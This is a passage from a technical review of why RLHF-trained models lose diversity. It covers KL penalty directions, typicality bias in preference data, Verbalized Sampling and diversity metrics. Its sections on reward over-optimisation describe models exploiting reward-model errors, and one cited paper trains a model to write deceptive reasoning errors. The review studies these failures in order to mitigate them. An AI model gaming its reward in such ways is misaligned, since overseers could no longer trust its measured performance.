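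For distributions flexible enough to match the target, like the second kind that GX-Chen and colleagues fitted, the rule reveals little about the final result, because forward and reverse KL both reach zero only at the target. *TMPO* makes a related mistake when it derives a guarantee of diversity from forward KL. It calculates that a forward KL of δ limits the error in any outcome's probability to √(δ/2), and says that reverse KL cannot offer this guarantee. But the calculation relies on Pinsker's inequality, which gives the same bound for reverse KL.

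The direction of the KL divergence still affects how a flexible model reaches the target. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) compared single gradient steps for distributions with a separate parameter, or logit, for each category. Reverse KL moved probability more aggressively than forward KL and reduced the probability of categories that were unlikely under the target. It is also slow to restore a mode that the model has nearly lost. If two outcomes should each have a probability of 0.5 but the model gives one of them 0.001, the forward-KL step on that outcome's logit is about 70 times as large as the reverse-KL step.

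Language models are very flexible, but they can't match every target exactly. Dymetman gives an example of a model that can't, and blames its collapse on the reverse-KL direction. He adds that reverse KL can't measure the distance to a target containing only correct answers because it is infinite for any model that ever makes a mistake, a problem that no choice of β fixes.

### A forward-KL penalty

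Some developers hope to cover more modes by penalising forward KL from the reference model instead of reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues note that others may have done so by accident, through the way GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, estimates its penalty. The objective becomes

$$J_{\mathrm{fwd}}(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p)$$

Apart from a constant, the penalty contributes β Σ p_ref(y) ln p(y). Its derivative with respect to p(y) is β p_ref(y)/p(y), and the derivative of the reward term is r(y). At the optimum, their sum must be the same number, Λ, for every answer, since otherwise moving a little probability from one answer to another would raise the objective. Solving for p(y) gives

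$$p_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

Λ must exceed the highest reward to keep every probability positive. Only one such value makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it equals the mean reward at the optimum plus β. This formula assumes that the reference model can produce at least one of the highest-reward answers. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) had studied the same penalty in a search algorithm and noted that its solution differs from the exponential one.

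The table compares the two penalties on the four answers, whose rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 2.

| β | Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverse | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| 1 | Forward | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.132 | 0.369 |
| 0.25 | Reverse | 0.003 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.856 |
| 0.25 | Forward | 0.062 | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.827 |
| 0.01 | Reverse | about 10⁻⁸⁶ | about 10⁻⁴³ | about 10⁻⁴³ | nearly 1 |
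| 0.01 | Forward | 0.0025 | 0.0030 | 0.0015 | 0.993 |

Under both penalties, D comes to dominate as β falls, and B stays twice as likely as C. At β = 1, the forward penalty gives D a higher probability than the reverse penalty does. The penalties differ most in how quickly the probability of a losing answer shrinks. With a forward penalty, it eventually shrinks in proportion to β, so a thousand samples at β = 0.01 would still include two or three A's. With a reverse penalty, it shrinks exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a forward penalty does not prevent concentration, but the choice of penalty can still determine whether a weaker mode ever appears.

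Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of this result for strategies, which are groups of solutions that training tends to reinforce together. With a forward penalty, the total probability outside the best strategy is at most

$$\frac{\beta\,\bigl(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{best})\bigr)}{\text{reward gap to the second best}}$$

If the gap is 0.1, β is 0.001 and the best strategy starts with 5% of the probability, it ends up with at least 99%. The same bound holds under a reverse penalty and under a Jensen–Shannon penalty, which compares each distribution with the average of the two.

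Unlike the reverse penalty, the forward penalty barely penalises outputs that the reference model would almost never produce, because it averages over the reference model's samples. Suppose a fifth answer, E, has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 3, perhaps because the reward model mistakenly scores nonsense highly. At β = 1, E gets 56% of the probability under the forward-penalised optimum and about 0.001% under the reverse-penalised optimum.

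The forward-KL penalty also doesn't make training behave like forward-KL minimisation, so intuitions about fitting a distribution by forward KL don't carry over to using it as a penalty. Minimising forward KL from a fixed target h to the model raises the log probability of samples from h, as supervised fine-tuning does. For each answer y, the derivative with respect to p(y) depends on the ratio h(y)/p(y). The derivative of the penalised objective has a similar term, β p_ref(y)/p(y), but it also includes the reward r(y), which does not shrink as p(y) grows. GX-Chen and colleagues show that matching the two gradients would require a target that changes with the model, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward.

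The direction of the KL penalty may matter in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained in mathematics. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful, which fits the table above, where at small β the forward penalty leaves more probability on the worst answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, take the opposite view of the trade-off and call the choice a neglected key to preventing diversity collapse.

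### Full support and negligible probability

Two papers appear to prove that KL-penalised training cannot collapse at all. *ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains models to design protein sequences that fold into a given shape. It proves that with any positive β, a point mass is never optimal if the reference model can also produce another sequence. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) studies a model that learns to write deceptive errors in mathematical reasoning. Its corollary, titled "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", states that if the reference model has full support, meaning it gives every output some probability, then so does p*.

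The proof in *ProteinZero* starts from a point mass and moves a small probability ε to another output. This lowers the expected reward by at most an amount proportional to ε. It also lowers the KL penalty by an amount that includes βε ln(1/ε), which is larger than any fixed reward gap times ε when ε is small enough. Giving the second output some probability is therefore always better than giving it none.

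The size of that probability resolves the conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues. Take two equally common outputs with a reward gap of 0.1. Moving ε away from the better one raises the objective only if

$$\ln \varepsilon < 1-\frac{0.1}{\beta}$$

At β = 0.001, ε must be below e⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻⁴³. The theorem is correct and the optimum has full support, but a billion samples from it would almost certainly contain only the better output.

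Juneja and colleagues note that when β is small, p* concentrates near the highest-reward outputs while keeping full support. This undercuts their claim that the model cannot collapse to a "low-support distribution", if low support means that few outputs have appreciable probability. Wang and colleagues say that a small β or sharply peaked rewards can cause concentration. Their own models also collapsed during training, and they added a separate term for diversity.

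### From the target to a trained model

The log-ratio identity holds at the optimum of the objective with a fixed reference model. Training may stop long before that optimum, and then a target ratio of e¹⁰⁰ overstates the collapse. Methods that repeatedly reset the reference model to the latest checkpoint accumulate tilts, so the total tilt can be stronger than a single β suggests.

Training can also produce a less diverse model than its target, p*. When two correct answers have equal rewards, p* preserves the ratio between them, so it cannot explain why a model's preference for one grows. GX-Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most of these settled on 1,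 the more likely answer under the base model, but the rest settled on 2, even though the target favours 1.

Gradient ascent on expected reward can make a common answer even more likely relative to a rare one when their rewards are equal. If each answer has its own logit, the step on that logit is proportional to p(y) times the amount by which the answer's reward exceeds the average. In the earlier example of two correct methods with probabilities of 30% and 2%, both rewards are 0.68 above the average. The common method's logit therefore rises 15 times as fast, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows beyond 15 to 1. The KL penalty pulls the ratio back toward its reference value, but only in proportion to β.

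*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) likewise traces the loss of diversity to biases in how training selects and reinforces correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the case of β = 0, where no penalty pulls the ratio back. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward collapse to the expected-reward term, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers must tune carefully. On this account, lowering β can do harm even when all correct answers have the same reward. The target's proportions stay the same, but the weaker penalty does less to keep the model close to them.

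## How errors in the reward reduce diversity

The reward-tilted target p* keeps two equally good answers in the reference model's proportions only if their reward scores are equal. Learned rewards contain errors, and at a small β, a small error in the scores becomes a large difference in probability. Outputs then become less diverse even if training reaches p* exactly.

### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that almost all preference data contain one such error. People choosing between equally good answers tend to pick the more familiar one, which the paper calls typicality bias. It cites psychological findings that people like what they have often met before and judge easily processed text to be truer and better.

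The paper uses the reference model's log probability as a measure of familiarity, because pre-training fits that model to enormous amounts of ordinary text. The reward then has two parts:

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for p* gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\beta}\right) = p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

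because exp((α/β) ln p_ref) is the same as p_ref raised to the power α/β. An exponent above 1 exaggerates the reference model's preferences.

Suppose coffee and tea are equally good suggestions, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. With an unbiased reward, p* keeps that split at every β. With α = 0.1 it does not:

| β | Exponent | Coffee | Tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.610 | 0.390 |
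| 0.1 | 2 | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 101 | nearly 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

The bias can also outweigh real quality. Tea becomes as likely as coffee only if its true reward is higher by (α + β) ln(0.6/0.4). Without the bias (α = 0), this required gap shrinks to zero along with β, so a strong enough tilt always favours the better answer. With α = 0.1, the gap never falls below 0.04, and if tea is better by less than that, coffee stays more likely at every β.

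Another way to see the effect is to write the average of ln p_ref over the model's outputs as −H(p) − D(p ‖ p_ref), where H is entropy. The biased objective is then

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[r_{\mathrm{true}}] - (\beta+\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \alpha H(p)$$

Typicality bias therefore works like a stronger KL penalty combined with a penalty on entropy itself.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers paired answers to the same prompt that had the same correctness rating, which gave 6,874 pairs. They tested whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting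 for correctness lowered the estimates to 0.46 and 0.49.

These values can't go directly into the exponent because they apply to the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 200 tokens each, 0.57 corresponds to an α of only about 0.003. With the Llama model, a difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of the higher rating by 1.42, which is a reward gap of about 0.35. At β = 0.1, tilting with a gap of that size multiplies the odds of the more typical answer relative to the other by 33.

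Some of the estimated bias may reflect differences in quality. Matching answers on correctness does not control for clarity or organisation, which make an answer more helpful and may also make it more probable. Quality may also explain the result of another check in the paper, in which five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. Those pairs were not matched for correctness, and a good base model might do this simply because the preferred answers were better.

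### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called Verbalized Sampling, which needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a stock joke, but when the request is for five, the most typical response contains five different jokes. The probabilities are meant to let the model describe the wider distribution it learned in pre-training.

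The paper proves that such a response can reproduce the reference distribution if the model writes down the right answers with the right probabilities. It does not show that models do this. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides some evidence that describing a distribution is easier than sampling from it. When a prompt called for a uniform choice among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

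The table gives results from *Verbalized Sampling*. The automatic score is 100 × (1 − average similarity between answers), averaged over the models tested. The human ratings run from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar) and cover one model per task.

| Task and measure | One answer per request | List of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
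| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for probabilities raised the automatic diversity score to 1.6–2.1 times its level with single requests. The AI judge's quality scores fell slightly, by 0.9 points out of 100 for poems, 1.2 for jokes and 2.8 for stories. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, achieved 59% to 89% of the gain in automatic diversity. Human raters saw a similar pattern for jokes, but for stories they noticed almost no benefit until the prompt asked for probabilities.

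*Gacha Decoding* (2026) points out that a list helps because the earlier answers are still in the model's context, so it can avoid repeating them. The model doesn't have this information when each answer is requested separately.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a plain prompt, which asks for all the answers the model can think of, with Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for probabilities. They measured diversity coverage, which is the sum of the distinct answers' quality scores divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. With 50 answers per open-ended question, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain prompt and 8.7% with Verbalized Sampling. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.0% and 9.2%. They concluded that Verbalized Sampling was no better than the plain prompt and possibly worse.

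The request for probabilities may not be the cause of the lower coverage. Liu and colleagues also tried the original Verbalized Sampling instructions with and without that request. On the same questions, GPT-4o's coverage was 7.3% either way, and on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, asking for probabilities raised Llama's coverage from 72% to 79%. The original instructions did worse than the plain prompt in most of these tests. However, the comparison involved only two models and much longer lists than the five answers that Zhang and colleagues requested. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), GPT-5-mini also scored lower for diversity on writing prompts with Verbalized Sampling (4.69) than with direct requests (4.96), although scores varied far more than this between prompts.

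Asking models for lists of answers lowers quality. When Liu and colleagues picked a model at random for each question, switching from single requests to full lists raised the number of distinct answers among 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. Later answers in a list were worse than earlier ones.

These results provide little evidence about whether typicality bias caused the collapse, because a model writing a list can avoid repeating itself regardless of why it favoured one answer.

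### Reward over-optimisation

Labelers may share a taste for the familiar, but a reward model also has errors because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. Tilting raises the probability of a high-scoring output whether the output is good or its score is too high. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, applies the log-ratio identity to this case. If two images are equally likely under the reference model and the reward ranks them wrongly, p* gives the worse image the higher probability.

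Random errors alone can reduce diversity. Suppose a prompt has a practically unlimited number of equally good, equally likely answers, and the reward model's errors on them follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. Tilting then lowers entropy by (0.1/β)²/2 nats. The effective number of answers, which is e raised to the entropy, falls by a factor of 1.6 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 0.05, and about 270,000 at β = 0.02. In the last case, the measured reward rises by 0.5 entirely because of the errors.

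In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how errors in the reward affect quality. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they optimised models against an imperfect reward model and scored the results with a stronger one, which they treated as the true reward. Optimising too far eventually lowered the stronger model's scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes the same finding as true performance starting to fall once the model's KL divergence from the reference model grows too large.

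Random errors alone do not explain that fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, true reward keeps rising as the tilt gets stronger, and a constant share of the measured gain is real. A fall means the errors are related to quality or get worse as the model moves away from the data.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give the second explanation in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Labelers compared answers drawn from the reference model, so the reward model is least reliable for answers that the reference model rarely gives, and optimisation can move the model towards those answers. Collecting new comparisons during training reduces the problem but is expensive. In Aouad and colleagues' theory too, the useful KL budget depends on the number of comparisons.

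Systematic errors in the reward push the answers to every prompt toward the same style, whereas random errors favour different answers for different prompts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases of reward models to patterns in their training data, where, for example, the preferred answer tends to be the longer one.

The KL penalty helps in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Without a penalty, reward training usually improved only modestly on the fine-tuned starting model. Training with a KL penalty worked better, and penalizing the size of the training gradient worked best in most cases.

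### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty protects much less if the reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential function. It proves that, for such rewards, a model can reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A new model gets a reward above 1,000 in 1% of its outputs, compared with one in a billion for the reference model, and otherwise behaves the same. Its average reward is higher by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.15 nats. If it instead gets a reward above a million in 0.001% of its outputs, the gain in average reward is at least as large and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If rewards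 were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 10 would require at least 50 nats.

If the extreme scores are errors, the new model is no better than the reference model. At least 99% of its outputs are unchanged, so it is also about as diverse, and measuring diversity would not reveal the problem.

That applies to a model held within a KL budget, whereas a fixed penalty weight β leads to collapse. An output with reference probability q dominates p* once its reward exceeds that of ordinary outputs by more than β ln(1/q), and a heavy-tailed reward always produces such outputs. The normalising constant Z is then infinite at every β, so p* does not exist and the objective has no maximum. Real models have finitely many outputs, so Z is finite, but a few outputs with greatly overestimated rewards can still dominate it.

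The evidence so far suggests that reward models are not this bad. *Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Their scores on random tokens and on text from a Llama chat model looked mostly normal, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. Using the best one in 1% of outputs would increase the KL divergence from the original model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

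The paper proves that a KL penalty is safe if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, but it acknowledges that they probably aren't independent in practice. It concludes that the KL penalty can't be the only reason RLHF works as well as it does.

### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues consider KL too weak for ordinary reward errors as well, and propose adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence:

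$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]-1$$

KL averages the logarithm of p/p_ref over the model's outputs, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. The ratio matters because the comparisons came from the reference model. If training makes an answer a thousand times more likely, that answer appears in the data only a thousandth as often as in the new model's outputs. In the heavy-tailed example, the second model has a lower KL divergence than the first, but its chi-squared divergence is higher, at about 100 million compared with about 100,000.

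With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the best p/p_ref grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially. In the example with equally good answers and random errors, a β of 0.02 reduces the effective number of answers by a factor of about 5 at most, compared with 270,000 under KL. The measured reward rises by 0.16 instead of 0.5, but the answers are equally good, so either increase comes entirely from errors. However, the 69% of answers in this example that score below a cut-off get a probability of exactly zero. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, χPO, keeps every probability above zero by combining the chi-squared and KL penalties. It requires changing one line of Direct Preference Optimization.

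χPO provably needs enough data to cover a good model's answers, but not every answer some model might give. The proof assumes a Bradley-Terry reward behind the labelers' choices and measures success by that reward. If labelers favour familiar text, the reward includes their bias, and χPO will learn it.

The chi-squared penalty also does little to prevent collapse among common answers. An answer with a reference probability of one half can at most double in probability, so the ratio of its new probability to its reference probability never exceeds two. If two equally common answers differ in reward by 0.1, the model still collapses to one of them at β = 0.001.

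*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes a related penalty based on the Rényi divergence. This penalty replaces the exponential tilt with a power of the reward, which limits the influence of extreme scores.

### Image rewards with a fixed taste

Systematic errors are easy to see in pictures. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* studies HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human choices between images. HPS-v2.1 tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures, so an image generator trained with it drifts toward one polished look, even when the prompt describes something else. The paper calls this Preference Mode Collapse.

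Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 for each of four kinds of variety. Some request portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features, and others name one of 27 art styles. The rest ask for several copies of an object, to test layout, or for a particular brightness, contrast or saturation. Only the layout score compares images made from the same prompt. The other scores measure variety across different prompts, so a low score partly reflects a failure to follow instructions.

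The proposed correction, D²-Align, changes what the reward model compares the image with. HPS-v2.1 turns the prompt and the image into vectors and scores how closely they point in the same direction. D²-Align learns a vector b, adds it to the prompt's vector to get e₊ and subtracts it to get e₋, and rescales both to unit length. It then scores the image against

$$\tilde e = e_- + 1.5\,(e_+ - e_-)$$

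The researchers first kept the image generator fixed and trained b for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected scores of the generator's images. Then they kept b fixed and trained the generator on the corrected reward for 20 steps.

The table compares FLUX.1-dev, the starting model, with several versions of it trained with HPS-v2.1. DanceGRPO, Flow-GRPO and SRPO are existing methods for training image generators on a reward. Lower face similarity means more variety, as do higher scores on the other three measures of variety.

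| Model | HPS-v2.1 reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with b | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

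The two models with the highest rewards lost variety on every measure, and human evaluators noticed the loss too. When 20 evaluators chose the model with the best tonal variety, they picked D²-Align 33.7% of the time, FLUX 26.7%, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. In a separate test of overall preference on 100 ordinary prompts, D²-Align won 48.2% of the votes against the other four models.

It is less clear that D²-Align works by removing the reward model's bias. The training of b does not identify which features of an image the reward model overrates. Because b makes the original generator's images score well, it may simply shift the reward toward what the generator already produces. The training lengths also differ: DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO ran for 300 steps, and D²-Align's generator ran for 20.

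Adding b to DanceGRPO is a fairer test, because the rest of the training stayed the same. Variety recovered, but the gain in HPS-v2.1 reward over FLUX shrank from 0.051 to 0.009, and most other quality scores ended close to FLUX's. Training that changed the starting model much less could produce the same pattern. D²-Align itself, though, beat FLUX on some measures it was not trained on. On ImageReward, another model of human preferences, it scored 1.771 against FLUX's 1.670.

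### Which causes would remain

Even an optimiser that always reached p* would fix none of these errors, because they are part of the target. Zhang and colleagues write that typicality bias can cause collapse even with a perfect reward model, by which they mean one that predicts labelers' choices exactly. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more comparisons does not remove such a bias. A reward equal to true quality would remove it, because α would be zero.

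| Cause of lost diversity | Perfect optimiser | Reward that predicts labelers exactly | Reward equal to true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality bias | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Random errors from limited data | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| A reward model's taste for one style | Remains | Remains only if labelers share it | Disappears |
| Small real differences in quality, at small β | Remains | Remains | Remains |
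| Gradient training that reinforces common answers | Disappears | Remains | Remains |
| Narrow fine-tuning data | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The last cause is the data a model is trained on before any reward is applied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Even a flawless reward can prevent little of the convergence if the reference model's answers are already similar. OLMo 3's answers to open-ended prompts, for example, were almost as similar before preference training as after it.

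## Measuring diversity and judging when its loss does harm

Reward models and human judges usually score one output at a time, so the average score doesn't show whether outputs repeat. Fifty copies of the best joke would have a higher average score than fifty different good jokes. To measure diversity, researchers have to compare outputs with one another or examine the model's probabilities.

### Measures of diversity

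Researchers can estimate entropy from the probabilities a model gives its own samples, and often divide it by the number of tokens. Two phrasings of one idea count as different answers, so entropy can stay high even when every answer makes the same point.

Other measures need only the outputs. Distinct n-grams is the number of different runs of n words in a set of texts, divided by the total number of runs. Long texts repeat themselves more, so this ratio falls with length. The adjusted version divides the number of different n-grams, N, by the number that C random draws from V equally likely n-grams would contain on average:

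$$\text{adjusted distinct} = \frac{N}{V\left[1-(1-1/V)^{C}\right]}$$

With V = 1,000, a hundred random draws contain about 95 different items and a thousand draws contain about 632. The plain ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.63, while the adjusted score stays at 1. Both measures count different wordings, so synonyms raise them even if the content stays the same.

Embedding distance comes closer to measuring differences in content. A neural network turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is 1 when the directions coincide and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Diversity is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs. This average doesn't show how the outputs are arranged. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that one dominant answer with a few odd exceptions can have the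 same average as a set of mild rephrasings.

The Vendi score turns the similarities into an effective number of different outputs. For n outputs, let K be the table of pairwise similarities, with 1s on the diagonal, and let λ₁, …, λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n. Then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The score is 1 when all outputs are identical and n when no two are at all similar. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 score 1.38. The score also depends on the sample size. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8, ten outputs score 2.4 and fifty score 3.5.

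For images, the counterpart of embedding distance is DreamSim distance, which comes from a network tuned on people's judgements of which of two pictures looks more like a third. The average distance between pictures made from the same prompt measures their visual variety, but broken pictures can also raise it.

None of these measures separates useful variety from noise, so random strings of words would score well on most of them. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, therefore use two numbers. Validity is the probability that an answer is acceptable. Diversity is the effective number of acceptable answers the model gives, divided by the number that exist. If a model asked for a random digit gives a valid answer 90% of the time, and those answers are split equally between 3 and 7, its validity is 0.9 and its diversity is 2/10, or 0.2. Calculating diversity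 this way requires knowing every valid answer, which is possible for digits but not for stories. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, used such random-choice tasks to show that outputs collapse during supervised fine-tuning and concentrate further in preference training.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat all valid answers as equally desirable, so their ideal is a uniform distribution. But for a simulated opinion survey, the ideal is the variety found among real people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divides that rate by the rate among people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people. On three large surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where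 the measure was the similarity of two programs, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

### Drift and pass@k

KL divergence measures drift directly, but computing it requires both models' probabilities. The Fréchet distance needs only samples. It summarises the embeddings of each set of outputs by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and compares the summaries:

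$$d^2 = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

With a single feature, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the reference outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 is at a squared distance of 0.25, and so is a model with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, but only the second has lost variety. Any model that has learned from the reward should have moved away from the reference, so a distance of zero is not the goal either.

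Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the standard estimate from n attempts with c successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem in 14 of 128 attempts has an estimated 62% chance of solving it at least once in 8 attempts (its pass@8). Researchers often use pass@k at large k as a measure of diversity, but it depends only on how often the model succeeds on each problem. A model that uses ten methods gets the same score as a model that uses one if they succeed equally often on each problem. At large k, lucky guesses also raise the score.

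### Comparing models at the same reward

Diversity usually falls as reward rises, so a method can look diverse just because it has trained less. In the four-answer example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the tilted distribution's mean reward from 0.94 to 1.85 and lowers its entropy from 1.33 to 0.52 nats. Judged by entropy alone, these two settings of the same method look like a diverse method and a collapsed one.

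A matched-reward comparison avoids this by using checkpoints with the same reward. For example, at a reward of 0.94, the tilted distribution and the earlier alternative of answering D outright 26.7% of the time have almost the same entropy (1.33 and 1.31), but the alternative is further from the reference model.

Two methods with the same training reward may still differ in quality, because one may have reached that reward partly by exploiting errors in the reward model. Matching them on a separate measure of quality, which neither method trained on, is safer. The comparison should also use the same number of samples and the same sampling settings, since both affect measured diversity.

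### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

*Artificial Hivemind* provides the best-known evidence that language models repeat themselves and one another. Its prompts are real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of 37,426 short English requests as open-ended. In the main experiment, more than 70 models answered 100 of these open-ended requests 50 times each. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail.

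In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and the 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

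In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the interpretation of these results, including the claim that the time metaphors formed two clusters. That claim rested on a two-dimensional plot, and in the Schaeffer group's own data such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. The group also labelled 2,150 answers shared by the original researchers and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The two-cluster description was wrong, but the answers look more concentrated than it suggested.

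Their criticism of the baseline matters more. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 is less extreme than it looks beside the median of about 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that express different ideas, using either an AI model's labels or automatic clustering to tell the ideas apart.

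| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by AI labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs reported in *Artificial Hivemind* | 81% | 61% |

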